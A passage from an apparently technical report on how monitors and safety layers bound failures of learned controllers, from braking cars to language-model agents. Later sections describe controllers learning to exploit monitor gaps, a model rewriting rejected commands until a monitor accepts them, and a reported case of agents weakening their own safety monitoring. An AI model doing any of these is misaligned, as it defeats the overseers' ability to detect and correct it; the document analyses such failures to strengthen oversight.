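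Other work builds room for a faulty model into the proof. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify a "tube" of states around the path that the fallback controller would follow. Let *L* be the machine's distance from that path, *r* the radius of the tube and γ the rate at which the fallback controller closes the distance. If disturbances and errors in the model can push the machine away at a speed of at most *d*, then after the switch

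dL/dt ≤ −γL + d.

At the edge of the tube L = r, so the machine cannot leave if d ≤ γr, and in the long run it settles within d/γ of the path. If the tube is 2 m in radius and γ is 0.5 per second, with distance measured in ordinary metres for simplicity, the fallback controller can keep the machine inside the tube against a push of up to 1 m/s. A push of 0.4 m/s would leave the machine at most 0.8 m off its path in the long run. This guarantee is better than a proof that any error in the model invalidates, but it still requires a known limit on d.

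Berrueta and colleagues, who tested the method on a full-size racing car in the rain, write that it requires no model of the untrusted controller, which is true of the guarantee after the switch. But to decide when to switch, their monitor also predicts the untrusted controller's path, and certifying that the controller may continue requires a bound on how sharply its motion can change.

### Learned certificates

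A barrier function is an example of a safety certificate, a function whose properties prove that a system is safe. For the car, algebra is enough to find one. For machines with many interacting quantities, researchers now often train a neural network to act as the certificate. Although this puts a trained network at the centre of the safety argument, the conditions on a certificate are precise, so a separate procedure can check whether the network meets them. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) states that a learned certificate carries no guarantee until such a check succeeds.

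The usual approach is a loop. One program trains the certificate, and a verifier searches for a state in which it breaks a condition. Any such state goes into the training data, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds nothing or time runs out. Verification is the bottleneck, and recent work attacks it in different ways:

- *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses a form of bound propagation, as Ghalan and colleagues did for steering networks, and handles much larger networks than earlier tools could.
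- Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, merge training with verification. Ordinary training reduces an error measured at sample points. Theirs covers whole sets of states, so an error of exactly zero is a proof.
- *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) deals with systems that preserve order, as the braking car does: if one car starts closer and faster than another and both brake equally, it stays closer and faster. Checking the worst corner of a range can then settle the whole range.

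A certificate that passes such a check is as good as one written by hand, because the proof concerns the function, not how it was found. This counts against a strict rule that every part of a safety layer must be non-learned. The useful requirement for a certificate is that it be verified, and writing a simple one by hand is one way to make that easy. The overview also describes weaker checks, which simulate many runs and conclude that the system is safe with high probability for a limited time. These provide evidence from sampling, not a proof about every state.

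*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes a monitor that verifies the certificate during operation, and only for states the machine could reach soon, instead of checking the whole certificate in advance. This can greatly reduce the number of points to check. With 100 grid points for each of six quantities, checking every combination involves a trillion points, while checking a single path involves about 100. The monitor has to cover every path the machine might take, so the real figure lies in between.

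The proof is another induction, and it again depends on assumptions about timing. If the monitor observes the machine every ε seconds and needs *h* seconds' warning, each check must look 2ε + *h* seconds ahead and finish in less than ε seconds. A car braking from 20 m/s at 6 m/s<sup>2</sup> takes 3.3 seconds to stop, so with *h* equal to that time and an observation every 0.1 seconds, each check must cover about 3.5 seconds of possible driving and finish in less than 0.1 seconds. If a check finds a fault in the certificate, it does so while the car is on the road, so the car needs a safe response that does not depend on the faulty part.

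## How much a monitor lowers the rate of failure

Regulators often want a number for the chance that the monitor contains a mistake when the controller fails, which a proof about a safety layer does not give. For flight-critical functions in airliners, the requirement is less than one failure in a billion hours of operation, or about 114,000 years. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish failure rates this low.

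Separate test results for a controller and its monitor can be multiplied only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the controller does. In that case, if the controller fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 1,000, there will be one missed failure in 10 million hours.

### Why multiplying failure rates can mislead

Engineers first tested this assumption on N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and a computer takes a majority vote on the outputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two American universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before all 27 ran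 on a million more. A program failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such tests. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

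One shared mistake concerned three points on a straight line. They form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of the two cases. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed on all 37 of those tests. If the failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures in a million tests would be 231 × 37 / 1,000,000, or about 0.009.

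The programmers were students and the programs were short, so the size of the effect may not carry over to industry. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misdescribed it. The main finding has held up in later work. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents. Two or more of the 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even when they were written in different programming languages.

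Voting among three of the agents' programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of this benefit came from the 27 of 48 programs that never failed, since a faulty program cannot outvote two faultless ones. The worst trios failed 419 times because their members failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by twelve language models on 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

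Littlewood and Rushby explain such results with a model by Littlewood and Miller, in which some demands are harder than others. A demand is a situation that requires the program to act. Let θ<sub>A</sub> be the probability that a program developed by method A fails on a particular demand, and let *a* be its average over all demands. Define θ<sub>B</sub> and *b* in the same way for method B. Then

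P(both fail) = ab + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both programs. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, and that each program fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on no others. Each program then fails on one demand in 1,000. The chance that both fail on a hard demand is 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/100, so both fail on one demand in 10,000 overall. That is a hundred times the rate of one in a million obtained by multiplying their separate failure rates. Fog could be a hard demand for both a driving network and its monitor if both used cameras.

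The covariance would be negative if each program coped well with the demands that were hard for the other. Designers can aim for that, but they rarely know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

### A monitor that may be free of faults

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is valid. The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Its main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults. The second system was hard-wired and simple enough that the claim was at least possible.

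They therefore ask whether the simple component can ever fail, rather than how often. A monitor is perfect in their sense if it would never miss a dangerous failure, however long it ran. Let p<sub>B</sub> be the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and f<sub>A</sub> the rate at which the main channel, which the monitor guards, fails dangerously. The rate of dangerous failures that the monitor misses is then at most f<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>.

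The proof considers a short interval of time.

1. In a missed detection, the main channel fails and the monitor does not notice. A perfect monitor always notices, so the monitor must be imperfect. Therefore P(A fails and B misses it) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
2. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails | B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
3. A flaw somewhere in the monitor says nothing about whether the main channel will fail in this interval, so P(A fails | B is imperfect) = P(A fails).
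4. The probability of a missed detection is therefore at most P(A fails) × p<sub>B</sub>. Dividing by the length of the interval turns P(A fails) into the rate f<sub>A</sub>.

The third step concerns a different event from the assumption that Knight and Leveson refuted, though the two may look alike. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, illustrate the reasoning with two urns. One urn holds every demand the main channel could meet, with a black ball for each demand it would get wrong. The other holds every program that a development process might have produced for the simple component, here the monitor, with a black ball for each inadequate program. Every new demand is a draw from the first urn, while building the simple component was a single draw from the second. A hard demand can therefore make the main channel more likely to fail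 without changing whether the monitor has a flaw.

With f<sub>A</sub> = 10<sup>−4</sup> an hour and p<sub>B</sub> = 10<sup>−3</sup>, the bound is 10<sup>−7</sup> an hour, or one missed failure in 10 million hours. This value of p<sub>B</sub> means that 999 out of 1,000 monitors developed this way would miss nothing, not that each monitor misses one failure in 1,000. The bound comes from assuming that the remaining monitor would miss every failure. The true rate for a particular monitor is therefore either zero or something up to 10<sup>−4</sup> an hour. Installing the same monitor in a million cars does not average out this risk, because either all of them have the flaw or none do.

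### Shared causes and false alarms

If the main channel and the monitor use the same sensor, one fault can make the main channel fail and hide the failure from the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby add a term M<sub>1</sub> for missed failures that come from shared equipment:

rate of missed detections ≤ M<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose a shared sensor causes such failures at a rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> an hour. The bound then rises from 10<sup>−7</sup> to 1.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, and the sensor accounts for ten elevenths of it. Even a monitor that was certain to be perfect would only lower the bound to 10<sup>−6</sup>. Giving the monitor its own sensor could lower it much further.

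A monitor also brings a new danger, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. Let *q* be the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, *r* the rate of false alarms if it is, and M<sub>2</sub> the rate of false alarms from shared equipment. If a missed failure costs c<sub>1</sub> and a false alarm costs c<sub>2</sub>, then

risk per hour ≤ c<sub>1</sub>(M<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub>) + c<sub>2</sub>(M<sub>2</sub> + rq).

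To see how the two costs interact, suppose a missed failure costs 1,000 units and keep the earlier figures for missed detections. For false alarms, take M<sub>2</sub> = 10<sup>−5</sup> an hour, r = 10<sup>−2</sup> an hour and q = 10<sup>−2</sup>, so the total rate, M<sub>2</sub> + rq, is 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup> an hour.

| Design | Missed failures, cost per hour | False alarms, cost per hour | Total |
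|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Monitor, false alarm costs 1 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 | 0.0012 |
| Monitor, false alarm costs 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 0.1111 |

The monitor catches failures equally well in the two lower rows. In the last row, though, it does slightly more harm than good, because false alarms do as much harm as the failures it prevents and are a little more frequent. Some false alarms are acceptable in a low-fuel warning of the kind missing on G-VATL, since the pilots would only work through a checklist.

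The formula leaves out the loss from failures that the monitor detects. Littlewood and Rushby assume that a larger system then takes over the function. If the fallback controller fails one time in 100, its failures add about 1,000 × 10<sup>−4</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 0.001 units an hour, nearly as much as all the missed failures in the table.

### Applying the bound to Ariane 5

The two inertial reference systems on flight 501 were an active unit and a standby, not a controller and a monitor, but the same reasoning applies. An identical standby shares any software fault in the active unit, so p<sub>B</sub> equals 1 and the bound is no lower than the failure rate of a single unit.

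The earlier example used a made-up one in 10,000 chance of hardware failure in each unit, which gave a one in 100 million chance that both would fail. If a shared software fault stopped both units on one flight in 10,000, losing both would be about 10,000 times as likely.

The shutdown resembles a false alarm, but the rule behind it worked as specified, so *q* could have been zero. Littlewood and Rushby point out, in discussing the display check on flight 903, that a monitor can perfectly test a condition that is a poor sign of the danger. How well the condition matches the danger varies with the situation, so they treat this match as a separate matter of reliability. On flight 501 the condition was any software exception, and the false alarm led to the loss of the mission.

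### How to justify a value for p<sub>B</sub>

The product depends on p<sub>B</sub>, which nobody can measure directly. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> credible for a simple component after thorough analysis, but they admit that no one has experience assessing such probabilities. A formal proof lowers p<sub>B</sub>, but not to zero, because the specification may be wrong. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection.

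Passing tests adds surprisingly little support for the belief that a program is perfect, because an almost perfect program would pass nearly all of them too. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor starts out believing that the program has at least a 22% chance of being perfect. The cautious upper bound on the chance that it is imperfect falls only from 78% to 76% after 100,000 tests without a failure, and it is still 76% after 10 million.

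Their remedy is to settle for "quasi-perfection", a probability of failure per demand of at most some tiny number ε. If a reactor's protection system faces two demands a year for 50 years, ε = 10<sup>−4</sup> gives about a 99% chance that it never fails. With p<sub>A</sub> as the main channel's probability of failure per demand and p<sub>B</sub> now the probability that the other channel is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

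P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p<sub>B</sub>) + p<sub>A</sub>p<sub>B</sub>.

Testing can support this weaker claim. In the same example, with ε = 10<sup>−6</sup>, 10 million tests without a failure lower the bound on p<sub>B</sub> to about 0.00014, but 100,000 lower it only to 0.74. The method therefore needs far more tests under realistic conditions than most physical machines can undergo.

The assessor's doubts about p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>B</sub> can also matter more than their product. Suppose an assessor believes, each with 95% confidence, that p<sub>A</sub> is below 10<sup>−5</sup> and that p<sub>B</sub> is below 10<sup>−2</sup>. Multiplying the two limits gives 10<sup>−7</sup>, but the guaranteed bound on the average probability of failure is about 0.05, because the system could always fail in the remaining 5% of cases. If the assessor is also certain that p<sub>A</sub> is no higher than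 10<sup>−3</sup> and p<sub>B</sub> no higher than 10<sup>−1</sup>, the bound falls to about 5 × 10<sup>−6</sup>.

A reviewer of the paper doubted that assessors would commit to even these few figures when they might face legal consequences. Zhao and colleagues reply that an assessor who cannot supply the figures should decline to make the claim. That is a fair answer, but it means that only projects with unusually good evidence about their monitors can use the bound. The value of 10<sup>−3</sup> used above is a plausible target, but an actual project would need evidence that its monitor meets it.

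### What the bound offers a learned controller

The bound depends only on the main channel's rate of dangerous failures, whatever causes them, so a developer does not have to list the ways the channel can fail. This favours putting a safety layer around a neural network. To show with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 hours, a developer needs about 30,000 hours of representative driving without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 cars could cover that in 300 hours each. Showing a rate below 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour by driving alone would take about 30 million hours. With a monitor, analysis of a much simpler component replaces most of that driving.

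This benefit depends on the monitor being simple enough to be free of faults. A monitor that recognises pedestrians with a trained network will almost certainly miss some, so its p<sub>B</sub> is close to 1 and the bound is about the same as it would be without the monitor. Such a monitor may still prevent many accidents, as Volvo's City Safety did in simulations of the Arizona crash, but the developer needs another way to show its value.

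One common approach is to measure the monitor's coverage, the fraction of dangerous situations in which it prevents an accident. Developers can then estimate the accident rate by multiplying the controller's rate of dangerous failures by the fraction the monitor misses. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) shows why they can't reuse the measured coverage after retraining the controller.

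The researchers trained a network to drive a simulated car by trial and error and saved five versions during training. The monitor, which did not change, was ordinary code that used laser measurements to detect obstacles and then braked. The researchers ran each version through 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, then repeated those scenarios with it. The table compares two of the versions in the easiest traffic and in traffic with twice as many vehicles.

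| Traffic | Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Second | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| Standard | Fifth | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

More training made the network safer on its own, but the crashes that remained were harder for the monitor to prevent. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the network and monitor together crashed 18% more often after the extra training. Averaged over all traffic conditions, reusing the monitor's coverage from the older version would have underestimated the newer car's crash rate by 39%.

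This driver crashed every few kilometres, so the figures don't apply to real cars. The design also prevented false alarms from causing crashes. The experiment does show that a monitor's coverage depends on which controller it is paired with. The results are consistent with Littlewood and Rushby's bound, which assumes that an imperfect monitor may miss everything. This monitor was imperfect, so the bound implied only that the car would crash no more often with it than without it, which was true of every version.

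### Training against the monitor

Terrosi and colleagues did not use the monitor's alerts in training, but a developer might well do so, for example by penalising the controller each time the monitor intervenes. The following argument is an inference from Littlewood and Rushby's proof, which does not address this case.

Training of this kind discourages only the dangerous behaviour that the monitor detects. Dangerous behaviour that the monitor misses can become more common if it saves time or earns reward. Knowing that the monitor is flawed then changes the estimate of how often the main channel will fail, so the third step of the proof no longer holds.

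Suppose that a controller trained against a flawless monitor fails at 10<sup>−4</sup> an hour, while one trained against a monitor with a gap learns to exploit it and fails at 10<sup>−2</sup> an hour. The correct bound is now

P(B is imperfect) × (failure rate if B is imperfect) = 10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−2</sup> = 10<sup>−5</sup> an hour,

a hundred times worse than before. The controller's average failure rate over both possibilities would hardly reveal the problem, since it would only rise from 1.0 × 10<sup>−4</sup> to about 1.1 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

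Searching during operation can have the same effect without any training. For example, a language model might rewrite a rejected command until a monitor accepts it. If each dangerous version independently has a one in 1,000 chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 1,000 versions passes is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. The monitor's error rate on each command is unchanged, but the search selects for commands that pass.

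The Simplex guarantee covers every command the learned controller could send, so the controller cannot get an unsafe command past the monitor if the proof is correct and its assumptions hold. But training could still lead a car into conditions that break an assumption, such as icy roads where the brakes are weaker than the proof requires.

Developers can protect themselves by measuring the finished controller's failure rate after all training, with the monitor connected, and using that rate as f<sub>A</sub>. They must identify failures by some means other than the monitor, because its alarms would omit the failures that matter, which are the ones it misses. A rate of 10<sup>−2</sup> an hour would probably show up within 300 hours of testing. A smaller increase, or one confined to rare conditions, could easily go unnoticed.

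The hundredfold increase is an invented figure. Terrosi and colleagues leave open whether including the monitor's alerts in training would further reduce the monitor's coverage. One could test this by training the same controller with and without those alerts and comparing how many of its dangerous failures the monitor misses.

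## Failures that a fixed monitor cannot sense or specify

The Ariane engineers could list the seven variables that might cause an Operand Error, and a range check on each would have caught any overflow. Designers have no such list for a trained network, so they cannot protect it against each fault individually.

Testing doesn't make up for a monitor's limits if the faults are numerous and individually rare. Bloomfield and Rushby, in the 2025 revision of their report, take an example from the safety researcher Philip Koopman. Two systems each fail once in a million demands on average. One has 100 faults, each appearing once in 100 million demands. The other has 100,000 faults, each appearing once in 100 billion. After a billion demands, testers will have found practically every fault in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. If they repair everything they have found, the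 first system almost stops failing, while the second still fails 0.99 times in a million demands. Bloomfield and Rushby think learned systems resemble the second, although the figures are hypothetical.

### Many causes, few effects

Countless causes can lead to the same few failures. The steering network in openpilot outputs only a desired curvature and acceleration, so fog, worn lane markings and a sticker on a road sign might all lead to the same dangerous swerve. A limit on steering deals with that swerve whatever the cause, including causes nobody has thought of. The single-pulse shut-off that AECL added to the Therac-25 worked the same way.

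Here, a failure is bounded if designers can completely state its dangerous effects in quantities the machine can measure, and unbounded otherwise. Because the definition concerns effects, a component with many unknown faults may still fail only in bounded ways.

A component with few outputs can still have unbounded failures, because the same output can be safe or dangerous depending on the surroundings. Braking at 6 m/s<sup>2</sup> is right if a child has run into the road and dangerous if a lorry is close behind and the road ahead is clear.

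| Component | Can anyone list its faults? | Dangerous effect | What a check must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion in the SRI | Yes | A number too large for its format | The size of one number |
| Network flying a drone in a fixed area | No | Leaving the area | The drone's position and velocity |
| Network driving a car in a city | No | Hitting someone, among others | Where people are and how they may move |
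| Language model giving medical advice | No | Advice that injures a patient | The patient's condition, and what the patient will do |

Whatever leads up to a car crash, only a few emergency responses remain in the last second, mainly braking and swerving, but a guard still has to detect that the crash is coming and choose the response that will prevent it. Some engineers argue that having so few responses bounds a car's failures where it matters, so the guard need not understand the circumstances. Against this argument, Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that needed 37 categories to classify 5.9 million crashes. They also cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against side-on collisions at junctions.

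### Guards with and without learned perception

A guard for a moving machine needs what Bloomfield and Rushby call a domain model and a local model. The domain model describes how things behave, such as how far a car travels while braking. The local model describes what is around the machine now, such as a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. People can write and verify a domain model for braking, but building a local model of a street usually takes a trained network.

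An assuredly guarded system has guards that use no machine learning, either to perceive or to act. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a "geofence", a specified portion of airspace. A conventional navigation system locates the drone, and a conventional guidance system overrides the neural network if the drone crosses a limit. With a suitable margin for turning, the drone stays inside even if every command from the network is wrong. The guard does not stop the drone from hitting something within the fence, so the designers must keep people and other aircraft out or accept that risk.

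In an unassuredly guarded system, the guards themselves depend on machine learning, typically for perception. A self-driving car's guard might apply its braking rule correctly but rely on a trained network to estimate the gap ahead. If the network misses a pedestrian, the guard uses the distance to the next object beyond and lets the car continue at full speed. Engineers now have better methods of combining sensor data than the Uber car in Arizona used, but Bloomfield and Rushby note that nobody knows how to provide assurance for those methods either.

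Designers can sometimes avoid learned perception by changing the machine's job. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus an isolated track instead of a route shared with traffic. The bus could then go only where someone has built the track, just as lane-keeping by radiating cable works only where someone has laid the cable.

Radar can also detect an obstruction without a trained network, but it reveals little about what the obstruction is. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a car's main network correctly identifies a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard detects only an obstruction and brakes hard. To avoid such false alarms, the main network would have to keep away from anything the guard might misjudge, even when its own assessment was more accurate.

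Bloomfield and Rushby propose following the practice of nuclear power stations, which have a normal control system, a second system that keeps the plant within a safe range while it runs, and a shutdown system in case the second fails. In a car, the middle system could be a second trained network that draws a wide margin around every object without deciding what it is. It would change lanes well before the box, so the emergency guard would not need to act. This makes a crude guard more tolerable because it intervenes less often, but it does not extend what the guard can detect. If the emergency brake ignores cars approaching from the side, the only protection against them comes from the trained networks, which nobody can assure.

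They also propose several conventional guards, each suited to a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might serve in slow traffic, while longer-range cameras with non-learned software might control speed on a motorway. A detector would recognise the conditions and select the guard. Recognising conditions is easier than recognising pedestrians, but the detector becomes as critical as the guards, because an error would activate an unsuitable one.

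### When the monitor's measurements may be false

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) works out when a Simplex monitor can still decide correctly if an attacker controls some of its measurements. The setting is a learned controller that distributes load among the cells of a mobile network. Many of the measurements come from handsets, which anyone can buy and tamper with.

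In the braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s must brake when the gap falls to 36.4 m. It has two gap sensors, one of which may be wrong, and they read 50 m and 20 m. No calculation on these two readings can establish whether the car should brake. With three sensors, of which at most one is wrong, two that agree must be right.

If an attacker can falsify *q* channels, the channels left after removing any 2*q* must still determine the system's state. The number doubles because the monitor cannot identify which channels are false. For example, suppose four channels together distinguish a safe state from a dangerous one. If the state is dangerous and an attacker falsifies two channels to fit the safe state, the readings are also consistent with a safe state in which the other two channels are false. For sensors that all measure one quantity, this condition is the voting rule n > 2f that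 Le Lann applied to Ariane 5. Al-Eryani's condition also covers channels that each reveal only part of the state over time.

He proves that, without measurement noise, the condition is necessary and sufficient for a monitor to guarantee safety if it intervenes only after the system has left its normal region. The proof of necessity assumes that the untrusted controller can steer the system into the states the monitor cannot distinguish. Where the condition fails, a better algorithm or a faster computer does not help, because a safe and an unsafe course of events produce identical readings.

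Designers can still improve the monitor's position in three ways:

- They can define safety more narrowly, because the monitor only needs to know which side of the safety boundary the system is on. Al-Eryani's model of six cells and eight channels tolerated one false channel when every cell mattered, two when only one cell did, and three when safety depended on the total load. Some other definitions gained nothing.
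- They can add channels that the attacker cannot influence. With three trusted counters inside the base stations, the number of false channels the model could tolerate jumped from two to six, which was every handset channel.
- They can make the monitor intervene if any state consistent with the readings is dangerous. The car with readings of 50 m and 20 m would then brake. In a simulated attack, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation let the load deviation reach 52.9 times the overload limit, while the cautious monitor held it to 0.58 of the limit.

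The cautious monitor stays safe, but an attacker can use it to force the fallback. That is tolerable if the fallback just runs a telephone network less efficiently, but less so if it is an emergency stop on a motorway.

The result is also useful for errors other than deliberate attacks, since it assumes nothing about how often errors occur or what they look like. Three cameras whose images all pass through the same trained network may count as one channel if the network is wrong about all of them. Al-Eryani can calculate the tolerable number because he has equations linking load to measurements, but no comparable equations link a pedestrian to the pixels of every image in which she might appear. For a street scene, the condition therefore describes what the monitor needs but gives designers no way to check that the monitor has it.

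### Harms without an agreed test

Better sensors would not help a monitor detect a failure if nobody had anticipated it and written a rule for it. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, according to Bloomfield and Rushby. A robotaxi that stops in front of a fire engine satisfies the braking rule, and stopping may even be its fallback. Designers could add a rule to pull over for sirens, but they would also have to decide whether the car may cross a red light or mount the pavement to make room, and what it should do if the only free space is where the crew wants to unload.

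Harmful advice is even harder to specify. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) considers a formal requirement that a chatbot never give any. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the requirement would need a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a network. The word "harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

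A guard that sees only text may not have enough information to judge it. A sentence telling someone to stop taking a medicine may be right for one patient and fatal for another. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a user asks a model to rewrite a passage, and the guard may be unable to tell whether the user is improving their English or disguising plagiarism. People broadly agree on what plagiarism is, so the guard's problem here is a lack of information about the user. In the fire engine example, the sensors may register everything relevant, but the monitor still lacks a rule to apply.

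Specifications also cause trouble in conventional engineering. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, know of no modern aircraft accident caused by engineers failing to verify software against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Flight 501 fits this pattern because the SRI did what its specification required. If experienced engineers miss requirements for machines with a few physical outputs, they will probably miss more for systems that converse.

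A monitor can sometimes be useful without a full definition of a good answer. If a language model writes a program or a plan, conventional tools may be able to check the result, however the model produced it. A bank could run a loan application twice, changing only the applicant's race, and check that the decisions match, without having to define who deserves a loan. This test would miss a model that used postcodes as a substitute for race, unless the bank also changed the postcode.

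### Components that can act on their monitor

The Simplex proof assumes that the untrusted controller cannot interfere with its monitor or fallback. Winther and Fredriksen require designers to provide evidence that neither the AI nor the monitor can make the conventional control logic fail. This is fairly easy to show for a network that can only send numbers for steering and acceleration, but an agent that runs commands on a computer may be able to change the monitor's settings, delete its logs or stop its process. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's October disclosure that agents using its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

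Access controls let fixed rules prevent some of these failures. A rule about whether an agent's account may write to the monitor's machine can be specified exactly, and conventional software can enforce it without understanding the agent's reasons. Limits on spending, network connections and file deletion work similarly. Together, these controls form a kind of geofence, and as with the drone, they do not prevent harm inside it. For example, an agent that needs to send email for its work can still send a misleading one.

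The monitor's information needs protection as well as its code. Al-Eryani shows that a monitor cannot tolerate any corruption if it only reads agents' messages and compares them with models of those agents, because all its sources are within the attacker's reach. If a coding agent reports that all its tests passed, a monitor gets better evidence by running the tests itself, on files the agent cannot alter, than by examining the wording of the report.

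### Assuring the model itself

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that engineers should put their effort outside the model. It calls aligning opaque models an intractable problem and urges developers to "start engineering systems that Use AI Safely". Safeguards inside a model rely on the same interpretation of the situation as the rest of the model, so one misinterpretation can defeat both, whereas an external check may not depend on that interpretation.

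The opposing view is that the evidence must come from the model's own training and testing. Winther and Fredriksen describe AMLAS, a method for assuring machine-learning components in which developers work through six repeated stages, collecting safety evidence as they build the component. This work is still necessary when there is an external guard. If a car's guard needs a trained network to find pedestrians, somebody has to justify trusting that network, and using it in a guard does not make that easier. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both approaches are needed where guards depend on learned perception.

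Training also has an advantage where no one can write the rule. People can judge which of two answers is more harmful without defining harm, and developers can train a model on those judgements. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such methods seem rather effective. They describe a test involving a scene for which a fixed monitor would have needed a rule. ChatGPT played an assistance robot watching a woman with shopping bags reach for a small child's hand near a car park, and it explained why it would offer to carry bags and not to take the child's hand.

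But one good answer is weak evidence that a million others will be good. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before release, but users still bypassed its safeguards within a day. Testers could also miss a deliberately hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

### Learned monitors

A learned monitor uses the same strength of training outside the model. Developers train a second network on examples of the harm and use it to monitor the first. It might recognise a fire crew at work, or advice that is dangerous for the patient described, where a designer could not write a rule to detect them. Bloomfield and Rushby add that better perception could reveal hazards earlier, so the machine could respond less abruptly.

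Such a monitor may share faults with the model it watches. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable. A developer can test for this only with a trusted way to decide which answers were wrong. For misleading advice, that may mean using expert reviewers, who are slow and sometimes disagree.

A learned monitor should be compared with the realistic alternatives for the same hazard. Replacing a drone's geofence with a learned judgement about where it is safe to fly would give up a strong guarantee. But a learned monitor that looks for people below the drone could be added without making it less safe, provided that the monitor could not override the geofence and its false alarms did no great harm. For hazards that no rule describes, the realistic alternative is often no monitor, or a person who cannot check everything.

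### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger assurance than testing can provide, for complex machines as well as simple ones. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it fails to. In the braking rule, the equations of motion are a small world model, the ban on reaching the obstacle is the safety specification, and the algebra serves as the verifier.

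The method does not require a list of the AI's faults or knowledge of how it works. It also allows learned parts within a formal specification. For example, a logical rule might forbid a robot to come within a metre of any person, while a trained network identifies people. The network can still be wrong, but the uncertainty is confined to one known component that developers can test separately.

Critics mainly doubt the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to simplified representations of the world rather than to the world itself. He notes that verifying a Mars lander's software guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the proposal merely moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He would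 prefer that researchers spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's authors, argues that a world model has to be true but need not be exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can support a guarantee without predicting the temperature. Similarly, a model of a street could allow for pedestrians walking in any direction at up to 2 m/s.

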